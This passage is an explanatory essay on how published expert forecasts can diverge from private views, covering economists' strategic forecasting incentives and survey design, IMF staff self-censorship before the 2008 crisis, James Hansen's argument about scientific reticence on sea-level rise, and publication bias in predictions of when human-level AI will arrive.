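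In the middle row, the contest raises a single forecaster's typical error slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73 points. But it reduces the typical error of the panel's average from 0.5 to 0.38 points, because each forecast contains more of what only its author knows. Concern for reputation instead raises the average's typical error to 0.75 points. A panel of attention-seekers can therefore have a more accurate consensus than a panel of honest forecasters, even though its measured disagreement is too high.

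The figures for reputation assume that the audience doesn't know forecasters shade their forecasts. An audience that knows can correct for the shading, so the forecaster gains nothing by it. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts then become vague instead of biased, because the audience can believe only broad statements, such as that growth will be higher than most people expect. The contest result does not depend on this assumption, because the winner is whoever's forecast is closest to the outcome.

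### Employers and the distance from the consensus

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of the following year's US economic growth, taken from the Blue Chip newsletter's December issues in 20 different years. They could not observe how employers paid their economists, so they used the type of employer as a guide. An industrial company wants an accurate figure for its own planning, while a one-person consultancy needs clients to have heard of it.

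| Employer | Average distance from the consensus (percentage points of growth) |
|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Others, including government agencies and insurers | 0.45 |
| Firms that build economic models | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

Independent forecasters were, on average, more than twice as far from the consensus as economists at industrial corporations, and they made the largest errors. As the model predicts, the type of employer had almost no effect on whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. But employer type explained only 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

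A forecaster who only wanted to be accurate could simply have stayed close to the consensus. Over the whole period it beat 37 of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Four firms beat it between 1977 and 1986, but none did so again in the following nine years. Forecasters knew roughly what the December consensus would be, because it was usually close to November's, yet many still chose to publish forecasts far from it.

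Laster and colleagues admit that this evidence for strategy is indirect. They also suggest another possible motive, the Rolodex hypothesis, named after the desktop card index. In this account, a journalist who wants a pessimistic quotation looks up an economist known for pessimism, regardless of that economist's accuracy. Forecasters who seek this attention should stay on the same side of the consensus year after year, while those who want to win a contest can be on either side.

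### Whether forecasters become bolder with age

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, reports that economic forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grew older and more established. An early version of the study, described in the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), used *Business Week* forecasts by 118 economists between 1971 and 1992. With every ten years of experience, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, which is a lot when growth is often only 2 or 3%.

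Much of the effect came from eleven economists who founded consulting firms bearing their own names and whose forecasts became much more unusual. The forecasts of those who stayed with one employer changed little. Mitchell and Pearce (2004) report in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* that the link between age and inaccuracy also disappeared once Lamont accounted for self-employment.

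If publicity caused this drift, the drift should be weaker when forecasters are anonymous. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, looked for it in the anonymous survey, and his results contradicted Lamont's. He argued that a difference in how the two surveys work could explain both sets of results. The obvious candidate for that difference is anonymity.

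However, economists in another named panel didn't drift away from the consensus either. Mitchell and Pearce examined forecasts of interest rates and the yen–dollar exchange rate in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1982 to 2002. Economists' interest-rate forecasts moved slightly closer to the consensus over time, by about 0.04 percentage points in ten years. The newspaper did not drop people for poor records, but some who made extreme and inaccurate forecasts may have left to avoid embarrassment, which would make the remaining veterans look more cautious. Lamont also studied growth, inflation and unemployment, on which forecasters may behave differently. Even so, publishing under their own names evidently isn't enough to make forecasters bolder with age.

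The finding about self-employment held up better. In the *Journal*'s panel, economists whose firms were named after them were between 0.13 and 0.22 percentage points further from the average interest-rate forecast than other economists, and about 1.7 yen further from the average exchange-rate forecast. Independent forecasters whose firms had other names deviated much less. Economists with their own names on the firm seem to want attention most, and they may also have no boss to object to an odd forecast.

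### Different names or different people

The main objection to comparing named and anonymous surveys is that they may attract different people. A named survey offers exposure, which is worth more to a consultant looking for clients than to a company economist. Banks and securities firms supplied about 62% of the forecasts from regular members of the *Journal*'s panel, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters includes university professors. So some of the gap between panels could exist even if every forecaster were sincere.

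The Blue Chip figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If half of a panel were independent forecasters and half worked for industrial corporations, the average distance from the consensus would be about 0.6 points. If only a tenth were independent, it would be about 0.4. Both numbers are approximate because the consensus would also move. Recruiting fewer independent forecasters could therefore reduce measured disagreement by about a third, even if every forecaster reported their true forecast.

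It is hard to separate the effect of the job from the effect of the person who holds it. When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each economist's usual distance from the consensus, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. Few economists had moved from one type to another, so the data could not show whether working at an independent firm makes economists bolder or whether those who start such firms are already bold. Lamont's eleven founders are better evidence that incentives matter, because their forecasts changed when they changed jobs. But some may have left their employers because their views had already become unusual.

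Another anonymous survey weakens the case that publicity explains why forecasts differ by type of employer. Mitchell and Pearce cite Pons-Novell's 2003 study of the Livingston Survey, which the Philadelphia Fed also runs and whose data do not identify respondents by name. The study found differences between types of employer like those in the Blue Chip panel, but no effect of age. If these differences appear even when nobody can claim credit, some of the difference must come from sincere opinion or from habits that anonymity doesn't change.

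Ottaviani and Sørensen report that forecasters often give an anonymous survey the same number they prepared for publication. This saves work and avoids the awkwardness of having two official forecasts. An anonymous panel can therefore also contain forecasts shaded for publication, and comparing it with a named panel will then understate the effect of publicity.

More recently, Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, looked for signs of strategic behavior in individual forecasts. They found that professional forecasters reacted too strongly to private information and too weakly to public information. A contest produces these errors because it leads forecasters to give more weight to their private information and less to the shared estimate. They found no such bias in forecasts made without strategic incentives. Gemmi and Valchev conclude that anyone who treats survey answers as sincere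 will overestimate how much forecasters disagree. The later version, Gemmi and Valchev (2026), includes a method of correcting for the bias.

An overconfident forecaster can make the same errors while reporting her honest view. In the example with equal precisions, an economist in a contest puts a weight of 0.62 on her own signal. An honest economist would do the same if she believed her signal's typical error was 0.79 points when it was actually 1 point. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professionals revise their forecasts too much, and they note that either strategy or psychology could explain this. They favour overconfidence because it can also explain why forecasters sometimes overreact and sometimes underreact to public news. If they are right, published forecasts may be close to what forecasters privately expect, and the disagreement between them is real,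 although the forecasters are too confident in their own information.

Evidence about stock analysts suggests that overconfidence is not the full explanation. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts gave their private information too much weight on average, but mainly when it made their forecast more favourable than the consensus. When it made their forecast less favourable, they overweighted it less and sometimes gave it too little weight. Overconfidence alone should affect good and bad news equally, but analysts had career reasons to prefer good news. Macroeconomists have less reason to lean in one direction, so this evidence doesn't settle whether overconfidence is enough to explain their forecasts.

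Publishing forecasters' names probably increases measured disagreement in surveys where the most accurate forecaster wins recognition, mostly among people who sell their own forecasts. Nobody has shown how large the increase is. Publishing names probably reduces disagreement among junior forecasters whose main worry is keeping their jobs. A convincing test would randomly assign the same economists to named and anonymous versions of a survey before they had prepared a forecast for publication.

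Names also let outsiders check for other biases. Lakdawala, an economist, writes in the *Milwaukee Independent* that he and his colleagues matched nearly 40 years of *Wall Street Journal* forecasts to political donations, voter registrations and work for partisan groups. They could identify the politics of 122 of more than 300 economists. When a Republican was president, those who leaned Republican predicted stronger growth than Democrats did, and were less accurate as a result. If an anonymous survey had the same bias, researchers would have no way of finding it.

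### When the members of a panel change

Changes in a panel's membership can move the average forecast as well as measured disagreement. In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed announced that 50 forecasters expected the US economy to grow at an annual rate of 0.7% that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that only 42 of them had answered both surveys. Eight had answered only the later survey and six others only the earlier one, so part of the fall might have come from pessimists replacing optimists.

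The change in the panel's membership can't have caused much of the fall in early 2008. If the published figures were simple averages and the 42 had not changed their minds, the six who left would have needed forecasts more than five points above those of the 42, and the eight newcomers more than five points below. A more believable gap of one point in each direction would have moved the average by about 0.3 points, which is small compared with that fall but could account for all of the change in a calm quarter.

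Engelberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with four forecasters. A and B expect inflation of 4%, and C and D expect 2%, so the average is 3%. In the next survey their expectations haven't changed, but D doesn't answer. The average rises to 3.3%, and forecasters seem more worried about inflation. If A is missing instead, the average falls to 2.7%. The four also differ in how sure they are. The middle half of each forecaster's probability distribution spans 2 percentage points for A and C, and 1 point for B and D. Average uncertainty therefore seems to rise when D is missing and to fall when A is missing.

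This matters because the differences between forecasters last. Between 1992 and 2006, a forecaster's uncertainty about inflation in one survey had a correlation of 0.59 with their uncertainty a year later, and 0.55 with their uncertainty four years later. One member rarely expected inflation to leave the range from 1 to 3%, while another regularly saw a moderate chance that it would exceed 4%. If either missed a survey, the panel's outlook would appear to change. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, also found systematic differences between forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey.

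An average of 34 forecasters answered each survey. A year later, about nine of them did not answer, and about ten others did. A comparison of two surveys a year apart therefore involved 43 or 44 people, of whom only about 25 had answered both.

If members missed surveys at random, their absences would add noise but no consistent bias. Engelberg and colleagues could find no evidence that the absences were random or that they weren't. The Philadelphia Fed's staff chose new members partly by judging who was suitable and partly by finding out who was willing. The staff did not know why members skipped surveys, though they guessed at workload and holidays. A forecaster who skipped a survey out of embarrassment over a bad forecast could give the same reasons.

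In *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants*, Clements (2021) compared the accuracy of people joining or leaving a survey with that of regular participants. Joiners and leavers were both worse at judging the probabilities of different inflation rates, and leavers also predicted growth less accurately. Most of these differences shrank or disappeared once he allowed for lasting differences between individuals. That fits a panel in which weaker forecasters tend not to stay long, but it doesn't show that people leave because of what they predict.

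As a remedy, Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individuals. They draw an arrow for each forecaster from her previous forecast to her new one. For the surveys before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the arrows show that nearly everyone lowered their growth forecast, but some became more certain of it and others less, a split that an average would have hidden.

For anyone who still wants a single number, it is better to calculate it only from people who answered both surveys. For inflation between 1993 and 2006, this made almost no difference to changes in the typical forecast, but it did affect changes in uncertainty. The usual method indicated that forecasters became less sure between 1998 and 1999, and again between 2001 and 2002, whereas uncertainty fell in both periods among those who answered both times.

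But this method leaves out everyone who answered only once, whose views may matter most. Engelberg and colleagues also calculate a range for the larger group, assuming that no missing member changed their forecast by more than the biggest change among those who answered twice. This range accounts for the missing answers, but it is wide because so many members are missing.

Following the same people over several years is harder still. In 2004 the Philadelphia Fed's staff considered setting up an experimental panel of forecasters who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found none.

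## Internal dissent at the International Monetary Fund and caution in climate assessments

Economists on a survey panel each give their own forecast, so anyone can see how much they disagree. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its members' economies and lends to governments in trouble, instead contribute to forecasts that the Fund publishes as its own. Scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also have to agree on a common text. Collective forecasts usually don't include a measure of how much the contributors disagreed. Researchers need internal documents, interviews or confidential surveys to find out whether some contributors privately expected something worse.

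### What the IMF published before 2008 and what some insiders thought

The IMF's two main publications are the *World Economic Outlook*, which is mostly about growth, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which is about banks and markets. Its economists also visit member countries and write reports on them for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. The IMF gave no clear warning of the financial crisis in any of these publications or reports between 2004 and mid-2007.

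The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of the Fund's management, investigated why in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators read internal and published documents and interviewed current and former staff, Board members, government officials, and people at banks and other international organisations. They treated agreement between independent sources as confirmation, and discarded an unusual view unless they found more evidence for it. This guarded against individual grudges, but in a study of dissent it may also have excluded the views of some lone dissenters.

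The documents show that some people at the Fund were much less confident than its publications.

| Period | Published view | View inside the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | It was hard to see where a threat to the whole financial system could come from in the short term | One director thought this was the calm before the storm and wanted urgent action to avert a crash. One department warned that the worst bubbles last long enough for almost everyone to believe in them |
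| 2006 | Financial innovation was making banks more resilient | Most staff reviewers, the management and many Board members were not convinced |
| Summer 2008 | The worst news was over | Many staff were still worried |

People voiced these doubts in 2005 and 2006, before the crisis, so hindsight can't have created them. But it may have influenced which doubts the evaluators noticed, because they started from the crisis and looked back for warnings. Someone in a large organisation is usually expecting a crash, so a fairer test would also count the internal warnings that were not followed by one.

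One of the pessimists, the Fund's chief economist Raghuram Rajan, spoke publicly. In August 2005 he told a Federal Reserve conference that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, and that banks might stop lending to one another if confidence failed. The Fund put his speech on its website but didn't change its work programme or main publications. Most people who explained this to the evaluators said that staff had thought his scenario improbable. Some thought that others at the Fund resented Rajan for taking the lead on financial issues. An expert can therefore publish a forecast under his own name without influencing his institution's forecast.

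According to the IMF's *Review of Institutional Safeguards* (2022), its economists build each forecast around a baseline, the most likely path for the economy. An economist who privately saw a 20% chance of a crisis could therefore sincerely agree to a baseline of steady growth, and her worry would belong in the accompanying discussion of risks. The *Global Financial Stability Report* mentioned many of the risks that later mattered, but didn't estimate how large they were. Government officials complained to the Independent Evaluation Office about long lists of warnings with no indication of which were likely or urgent. The published reports therefore included many of the pessimists' concerns, but not the probabilities that would have distinguished pessimists from optimists.

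The Board also held confidential sessions on the world economy, where staff mostly sounded no gloomier than they did in public. In March 2007 they saw no need for a fundamental reassessment of the global outlook, and in July they raised their growth forecast. This is the best evidence that many of them believed what the Fund published, because staff who expected a crisis and hid it only from the public should have sounded gloomier in these sessions. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the directors present represented the same governments that staff were nervous about criticising.

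### Fear, deference and sincere belief

Several senior staff members told the Independent Evaluation Office that expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Staff who went along with the prevailing view faced no penalty when it turned out to be wrong, and opinions moved towards the middle. Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts the same behaviour, because being wrong along with others harms a person's reputation less than being wrong alone.

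Staff were also wary of governments. Economists who worked on large countries expected management to side with the government in any dispute. Governments rarely asked the Fund to replace the head of a visiting team, but staff throughout the Fund knew it happened, and the evaluators thought this might have made others more careful. Officials in some large advanced economies openly pressed teams to tone down their criticism, and one economist described the final meetings as negotiations over wording.

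But staff reported no open pressure from the United States, where the crisis began, and the Fund failed to give a clear warning there too, so open pressure can't be the main explanation. The evaluators thought self-censorship was the only political constraint that might have made a major difference, but they admitted that their ranking of causes was subjective.

Many economists may have had no pessimistic forecast to censor. Most IMF staff believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble and that rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. They were sometimes in awe of those countries' central banks, which had better data and many highly qualified economists. The evaluators called this groupthink and intellectual capture. If an economist adopts the central bank's view without forming her own, even a confidential survey would find that she agrees with the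 published forecast.

The Fund's teams were more willing to criticise emerging economies and smaller advanced ones than the largest economies. They may have been afraid to criticise the largest, whose governments have more power over the Fund, but sincere belief could explain the difference equally well, because staff thought crises happened in the other countries and not in the largest economies.

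IMF teams kept some warnings from the public deliberately, and arguably responsibly. Nearly all the government officials the evaluators interviewed accepted that a public warning can start the panic it predicts. The teams therefore sometimes delivered their most sensitive messages in private conversation. Some officials later admitted that they couldn't remember these messages, because only the team's official concluding statement was in writing. These economists did disclose their views, but only to a few people, as the stock analysts may have done by telephoning fund managers before publishing a downgrade.

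The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* summarises a questionnaire that one of the Fund's regional departments gave its own staff in October 2009. Just under half of the economists agreed that their ideas and opinions were considered and listened to. Fewer than a third agreed that their department was heard when the Fund reviewed its main publications and policy papers. Almost half saw incentives as a serious obstacle to being heard, for example because people got little credit for good comments. One respondent wrote that staff had lacked the courage to take on the largest economies.

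These answers have several weaknesses. The summary gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate, and the department's countries were among those the crisis had hit hardest. The survey also took place a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when it was more respectable to have had earlier doubts. Economists who feel that nobody listens have presumably spoken up, so the survey is better evidence that the Fund ignored its staff than that they kept quiet.

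Evidence from the Fund's research departments and other units points more directly to shading. Most of the staff who answered a survey for a separate evaluation of IMF research said that their conclusions had to align with the Fund's views. The Independent Evaluation Office also found that many studies' conclusions did not seem to follow from their analysis, and that some studies seemed to have been designed with the conclusions in mind. These were studies rather than forecasts, but many of the Fund's economists produce both.

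### How the IMF answered

In January 2011 the Fund's Managing Director broadly endorsed the recommendations and called the failure to give adequate warning humbling. He suggested letting outside experts, including some known to disagree with the Fund, comment on staff reports before the Board discussed them. Many directors also saw value in giving important minority views more space in the official summaries of Board discussions. That would have let readers see some of the disagreement that a collective forecast hides.

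IMF staff agreed that the Fund had failed to call attention to the growing risks, but disputed part of the explanation for this failure. They argued that "groupthink" was as much a description of what had happened as an explanation. They thought staff had probably considered contrarian opinions but wrongly judged that the evidence for the mainstream view was stronger. They also pointed out that most financial experts elsewhere, including people with very different backgrounds, had missed the crisis.

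Most outside experts also failed to foresee the financial crisis, though they didn't have to worry about promotion at the IMF. This is a good reason not to blame the IMF's whole failure on fear. It is a weaker defence against the narrower charge of selective disclosure, because internal reviewers doubted in 2006 that banks had become more resilient, and their doubts hardly affected the published message.

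Staff also objected to the advice to err more often on the side of emphasising risks. They feared that economists would routinely list every possible danger, and that governments would stop paying attention after too many false alarms. If an institution overcorrected in this way, its published warnings would still differ from its economists' private forecasts, but by being more pessimistic.

### Whether staff speak more freely now

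A later evaluation of the Fund's work in Europe's debt crisis found similar problems. The Japan Times' *Airing IMF's dirty laundry* (2016) reports that IMF staff had sometimes noticed booming credit and large deficits but played down their implications. According to Gulf News' *The IMF watchdog does come with a bite*, the evaluators described staff as cowed by their European counterparts. Much of this happened before the Fund could have acted on the 2011 recommendations, so it isn't a fair test of whether they worked.

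The *Review of Institutional Safeguards* is more useful because it came 11 years later. The Fund's Board ordered it after an investigation into the data in the World Bank publication *Doing Business*. The IMF concluded that its safeguards were generally robust but that its culture still gave staff too little incentive to dissent. It also identified forecasts as a particular source of pressure. Journalists often report differences between the Fund's forecast, the government's and the consensus, and this coverage can subtly push staff to censor themselves.

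The Fund's forecasting process can add to the pressure towards agreement. Country teams make their own projections, which economists at headquarters add up and compare with a global model's results. The two sides then revise their figures until they converge. The process also flags any large change from a team's previous projection. These checks catch mistakes and keep the national forecasts consistent with one another, but they also force a team with an unusual view to defend it repeatedly.

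In a survey for the review, 18% of staff said that others had unduly influenced their work. The survey didn't cover how this happened, so the figure may include pressure from governments, managers and colleagues. The figure also can't be used to show a trend, because the 2009 questionnaire had different questions and went to only one department.

If staff who had experienced undue influence were more or less likely to answer than their colleagues, the 18% is also biased. If they were twice as likely to answer (a selection ratio of 2), the true share would be about 10%. If they were half as likely (a ratio of 0.5), perhaps because they feared being identified, it would be about 31%. Low participation is a problem in surveys at the Fund. In 2019 its evaluators sent a questionnaire on another subject to 1,311 economists and other specialists, and only 14% replied, according to the IMF Independent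 Evaluation Office's *Results of IMF and World Bank Staff Surveys*.

The Fund adopted a long list of reforms after the review, including stronger protection against retaliation and clearer rules for contact between staff and directors' offices. The IMF's *Update on Implementation Plan to Address the Recommendations* (2023) described a 2022 staff survey as a benchmark for measuring trust and willingness to speak up. The Fund's internal auditors found that it had completed 65 of the 71 planned actions by May 2025, but the IMF's *OIA Second Progress Assessment of the Implementation of the Recommendations* (2025) explains that they checked only whether the actions were complete, not whether they worked.

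The audit also records that staff found too little demand for a separate channel for complaints about undue influence. Existing offices will instead track such cases and discuss them with management and the Board each year. However, a low number of complaints would be weak evidence of candour, because an economist who softens her forecast before anyone sees it has no incident to report.

A 2018 review found that the Fund had systematically overestimated growth in countries that borrowed from it. This doesn't prove that staff skewed the forecasts, because in those cases they have to assume that the government will carry out all the policies it has promised. An economist who doubts this may privately expect lower growth and still publish an honest calculation of what would happen if the government did.

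### Hansen's case for scientific reticence

The same distinction matters in climate science, where projections usually depend on an assumption about future emissions. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen describes testifying in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing as in the IPCC's "business-as-usual" scenarios. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed with him.

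Hansen couldn't immediately think of one. But in conversations and emails, he had sensed deep concern among scientists about what continued warming would do to the ice sheets. He concluded that they were reluctant to express it in public, and called this reluctance "scientific reticence".

Hansen thought career concerns were part of the reason for this caution. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer suggested that warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain more authority, and he believed they also found it easier to get funding. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and specifically criticised the paper.

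Hansen also blamed ordinary scientific habits. He wrote that journals more readily accept papers that make modest claims and include many caveats. This caution protects science from error, and Hansen accepted that it helps give IPCC reports their authority. But it can delay a warning when new evidence points to a sudden change, because each paper differs only slightly from the last.

Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed. His evidence came from colleagues who talked or wrote to him, and scientists who shared his concern may have been more likely to contact him. The funding decision shows that one agency objected to one paper, but not that other scientists changed what they published as a result. Hansen acknowledged that warnings about climate change might even have increased funding for the field, though not for the individuals who gave them.

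Hansen's most suggestive evidence concerns a conference in the late 1980s, shortly after he had told Congress that human activity was already causing a period of strong warming. Many of those present seemed to disagree with him. But participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that, in a secret ballot, most people there would say that greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen was "telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

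This nearly describes selective disclosure, but nobody held the ballot. The participants were guessing what their colleagues thought, which people often get wrong. They were also guessing at colleagues' views on whether warming had started, not on how bad it would become. Scientists could have agreed with Hansen that warming was probable and still thought he expressed too much certainty.

### The missing part of the sea-level projection

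In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The IPCC said it could not evaluate possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, so it left them out. Hansen expected those changes to dominate the rise. He complained that the public would treat the figures as a forecast of the total, and noted that journalists were already reporting that the expected rise had shrunk.

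Leaving out a quantity that nobody can estimate is different from shading a forecast, particularly when the authors disclose the omission, but it can mislead readers in the same direction. A scientist who privately expected a sea-level rise of several metres could sign the report without contradicting herself, because the published range excluded the process that worried her.

Hansen illustrated how large the missing part might be. He assumed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade, which adds up to about 5 metres over nine decades. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time was right, and the result depends heavily on it.

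| How quickly the ice sheets' contribution doubles | Total rise from ice sheets, 2005–2095 |
|---|---|
| It never doubles | 0.09 metres |
| Every 20 years | 0.5 metres |
| Every 15 years | 1.1 metres |
| Every 10 years | 5.1 metres |

There was little evidence about the doubling time, so two honest glaciologists could give answers that differed by a factor of ten. Hansen accepted that some glaciologists sincerely expected ice sheets to respond slowly, because their models reproduced changes that had taken thousands of years. He thought the models were wrong because they generally left out processes such as meltwater running down crevasses and lubricating the ice below. To the extent that his colleagues trusted those models, they were disagreeing with him rather than being reticent.

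### What a secret ballot of climate scientists could show

A confidential poll could provide the kind of evidence Hansen lacked, but only if scientists were asked the right question. If they were asked how much warming they expect by 2100, the answer would depend on how the climate responds to emissions and on what governments, companies and consumers do. IPCC projections cover the climate's response but use scenarios for what people do.

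In this example with invented figures, two scientists, Carla and David, agree exactly on how much warming each of three scenarios would cause but disagree about politics.

| Scenario | Warming by 2100 | Chance according to Carla | Chance according to David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep cuts in emissions | 1.8°C | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate cuts | 2.7°C | 40% | 50% |
| Continued growth | 4.0°C | 10% | 40% |
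| Expected warming | | 2.4°C | 3.1°C |

David's answer is 0.7°C higher than Carla's, although they agree about the climate. Suppose Carla privately believed each scenario would bring 30% more warming than the assessments projected. Her answer would then also be 3.1°C. A newspaper that saw only the two answers couldn't tell that Carla had withheld an alarming view of the climate and that David was only pessimistic about governments.

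High expected warming in such a poll would therefore not show that scientists had toned down their assessments. To test whether they had, the organisers would have to specify a path for emissions, ask how much warming or sea-level rise would follow, and compare the confidential answers with the range in the assessment. Hansen likewise made his disputed claim about sea level for a specific scenario, business as usual.

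Asking the broader question could still reveal another kind of withheld forecast. A scientist might say publicly that governments can meet a climate target while privately expecting them to miss it. She could sincerely believe both, since a target can be achievable but unlikely to be met. To show that she had altered her forecast in public, researchers would need a public statement that governments would meet the target, not just that they could. Her training makes her an authority on how the climate responds to emissions, but it gives her much less of an advantage in predicting elections or energy prices.

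Who chooses to respond could bias either kind of poll. The most worried scientists may be the most eager to answer, because they want to warn people. But if Hansen was right, many worried scientists avoid attracting attention and might ignore a poll that would print their names. Anonymity would remove much of their reason to stay silent, but it wouldn't make those who want to warn people less eager to answer.

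Suppose a poll goes to 1,000 climate scientists and 400 reply. Of those, 240, or 60%, expect at least 3°C of warming. If none of the 600 who didn't reply expected that much, the true share would be 24%, and if all of them did, it would be 84%. Less extreme assumptions also make a large difference. If scientists who expect at least 3°C were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 43% of those invited. If they were half as likely, they would make up 75%.

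## Public predictions of when human-level AI will arrive

Most predictions of human-level AI (roughly, machines that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) came from experts who chose to name a date in a book or to a journalist. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, made by the research project AI Impacts. Nobody knows how many experts had a view and never published it, so we can't calculate a response rate.

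Most experts who haven't publicly predicted when human-level AI will arrive probably expect slow progress. Someone who expects it in 200 years has less reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 20, and may never bring it up.

### Why early dates get published more often

In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015), AI Impacts gives several reasons why published predictions may favour early dates. One is that people are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't believe that it works. AI Impacts accepts that this habit would favour very late dates as well as very early ones, and which of the two is surprising depends on the mood of the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions running as far as 2050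 in January 2018 because he saw an immense amount of hype, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). He has reviewed them every January since.

People also talk more about dangers that seem close, which makes predictions of early dates, but not late ones, more likely to be published. An expert who expects human-level AI within a decade is likely to be more worried than one who expects it in a century, and publishers are probably keener on alarming books.

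Other slow forecasts are made publicly but not counted. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to convince judges that it is human. According to Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, they intended it to be the first long-term bet run by the Long Now Foundation, with the proceeds going to charity. Kapor made the formal prediction, that no computer would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil challenged it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) quotes the prediction in full. Yet a widely used collection of AI predictions lists the bet as a forecast by Kurzweil and leaves Kapor out.

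Several forecasts of exactly 70 years in the same collection came from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers counted the first answer as a prediction and ignored the other two. If the question had mentioned 50 years, the collection would have contained forecasts of 50 years instead, whatever the group believed.

A careful compiler can correct both of those mistakes, but can't include forecasts that were never stated, and some forecasts of a late arrival never are. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it. The other five describe a world without it, so they don't appear to have predicted when it will arrive. If each person expects AI in the middle of their decade, the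 ten forecasts have a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of 29 years. The five visible forecasts have a median of 2025 and a standard deviation of 14 years, so about half of the disagreement is hidden even though nobody lied or refused to answer.

Even outspoken sceptics may not publish a forecast specific enough to count. A commenter on *2023 in AI predictions*, a list by the researcher Jessica Taylor, asked whether Andrew Ng or Yann LeCun, two well-known AI scientists, had ever predicted that human-level AI would not arrive before a particular date. The commenter had done a quick search and found nothing.

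### Statements compared with surveys

AI Impacts expected surveys to suffer less from these problems. Filling in a questionnaire takes much less effort than writing a book, most surveys are anonymous, and people usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions. The gap between survey answers and voluntary statements might therefore show how much the tendency to publish early dates distorts the record.

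For the statements, AI Impacts used the collection that had left out Kapor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, had commissioned it. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results listed as if they were individuals' predictions, and some data collected in a biased way, and added some missing predictions, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. These changes reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65. For each statement, AI Impacts then estimated a year by which the speaker thought human-level AI was more likely than not.

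Three surveys of mixed groups had medians within the range of comparable statements. For the other four, AI Impacts could calculate a gap.

| People surveyed | Median of comparable statements | Median of survey | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers interviewed by Alexander Kruel | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Researchers on general AI interviewed by Kruel | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| Attendees of a 2009 conference on general AI | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
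| Bainbridge's survey, mostly of people outside AI | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts concluded that voluntary statements were probably too early by less than a decade, and described even that as a very rough estimate.

The last row is especially unreliable. It uses a median of 2062 for statements by people outside AI, but the same page gives 2101 for such statements since 2000, based on only six people. Using 2101 would reverse the 23-year gap to one of 16 years in the other direction. The average gap in the other three rows is about five years. Kruel's interviews also appear on both sides of the comparison, because they were somewhere between a survey and a set of public statements.

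Another weakness may have made the gap look too small. A person who expects human-level AI in 2030 but says only that it will exist by 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060. So some of the volunteers may have expected it even earlier than their recorded dates.

AI Impacts did not try to control for most of the differences between people who volunteered predictions and people who answered surveys. Part of the gap between the two groups' predictions may therefore come from who was in each group rather than the setting in which they spoke, as with named and anonymous panels of economists.

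### Why researchers on general AI expect it sooner

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the typical expert forecast puts human-level AI too early because of who becomes an expert. People who think AI will succeed are more likely to go into AI research, and those who think it will succeed soon are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle almost any mental task.

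Among statements since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, a gap of 18 years. These two groups made 29 of the 41 statements, and 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted one or both groups.

If sceptics about human-level AI had chosen other careers, the median forecast among AI researchers would be too early even if every researcher published a sincere forecast. This differs from selective disclosure because it doesn't require any expert to withhold anything.

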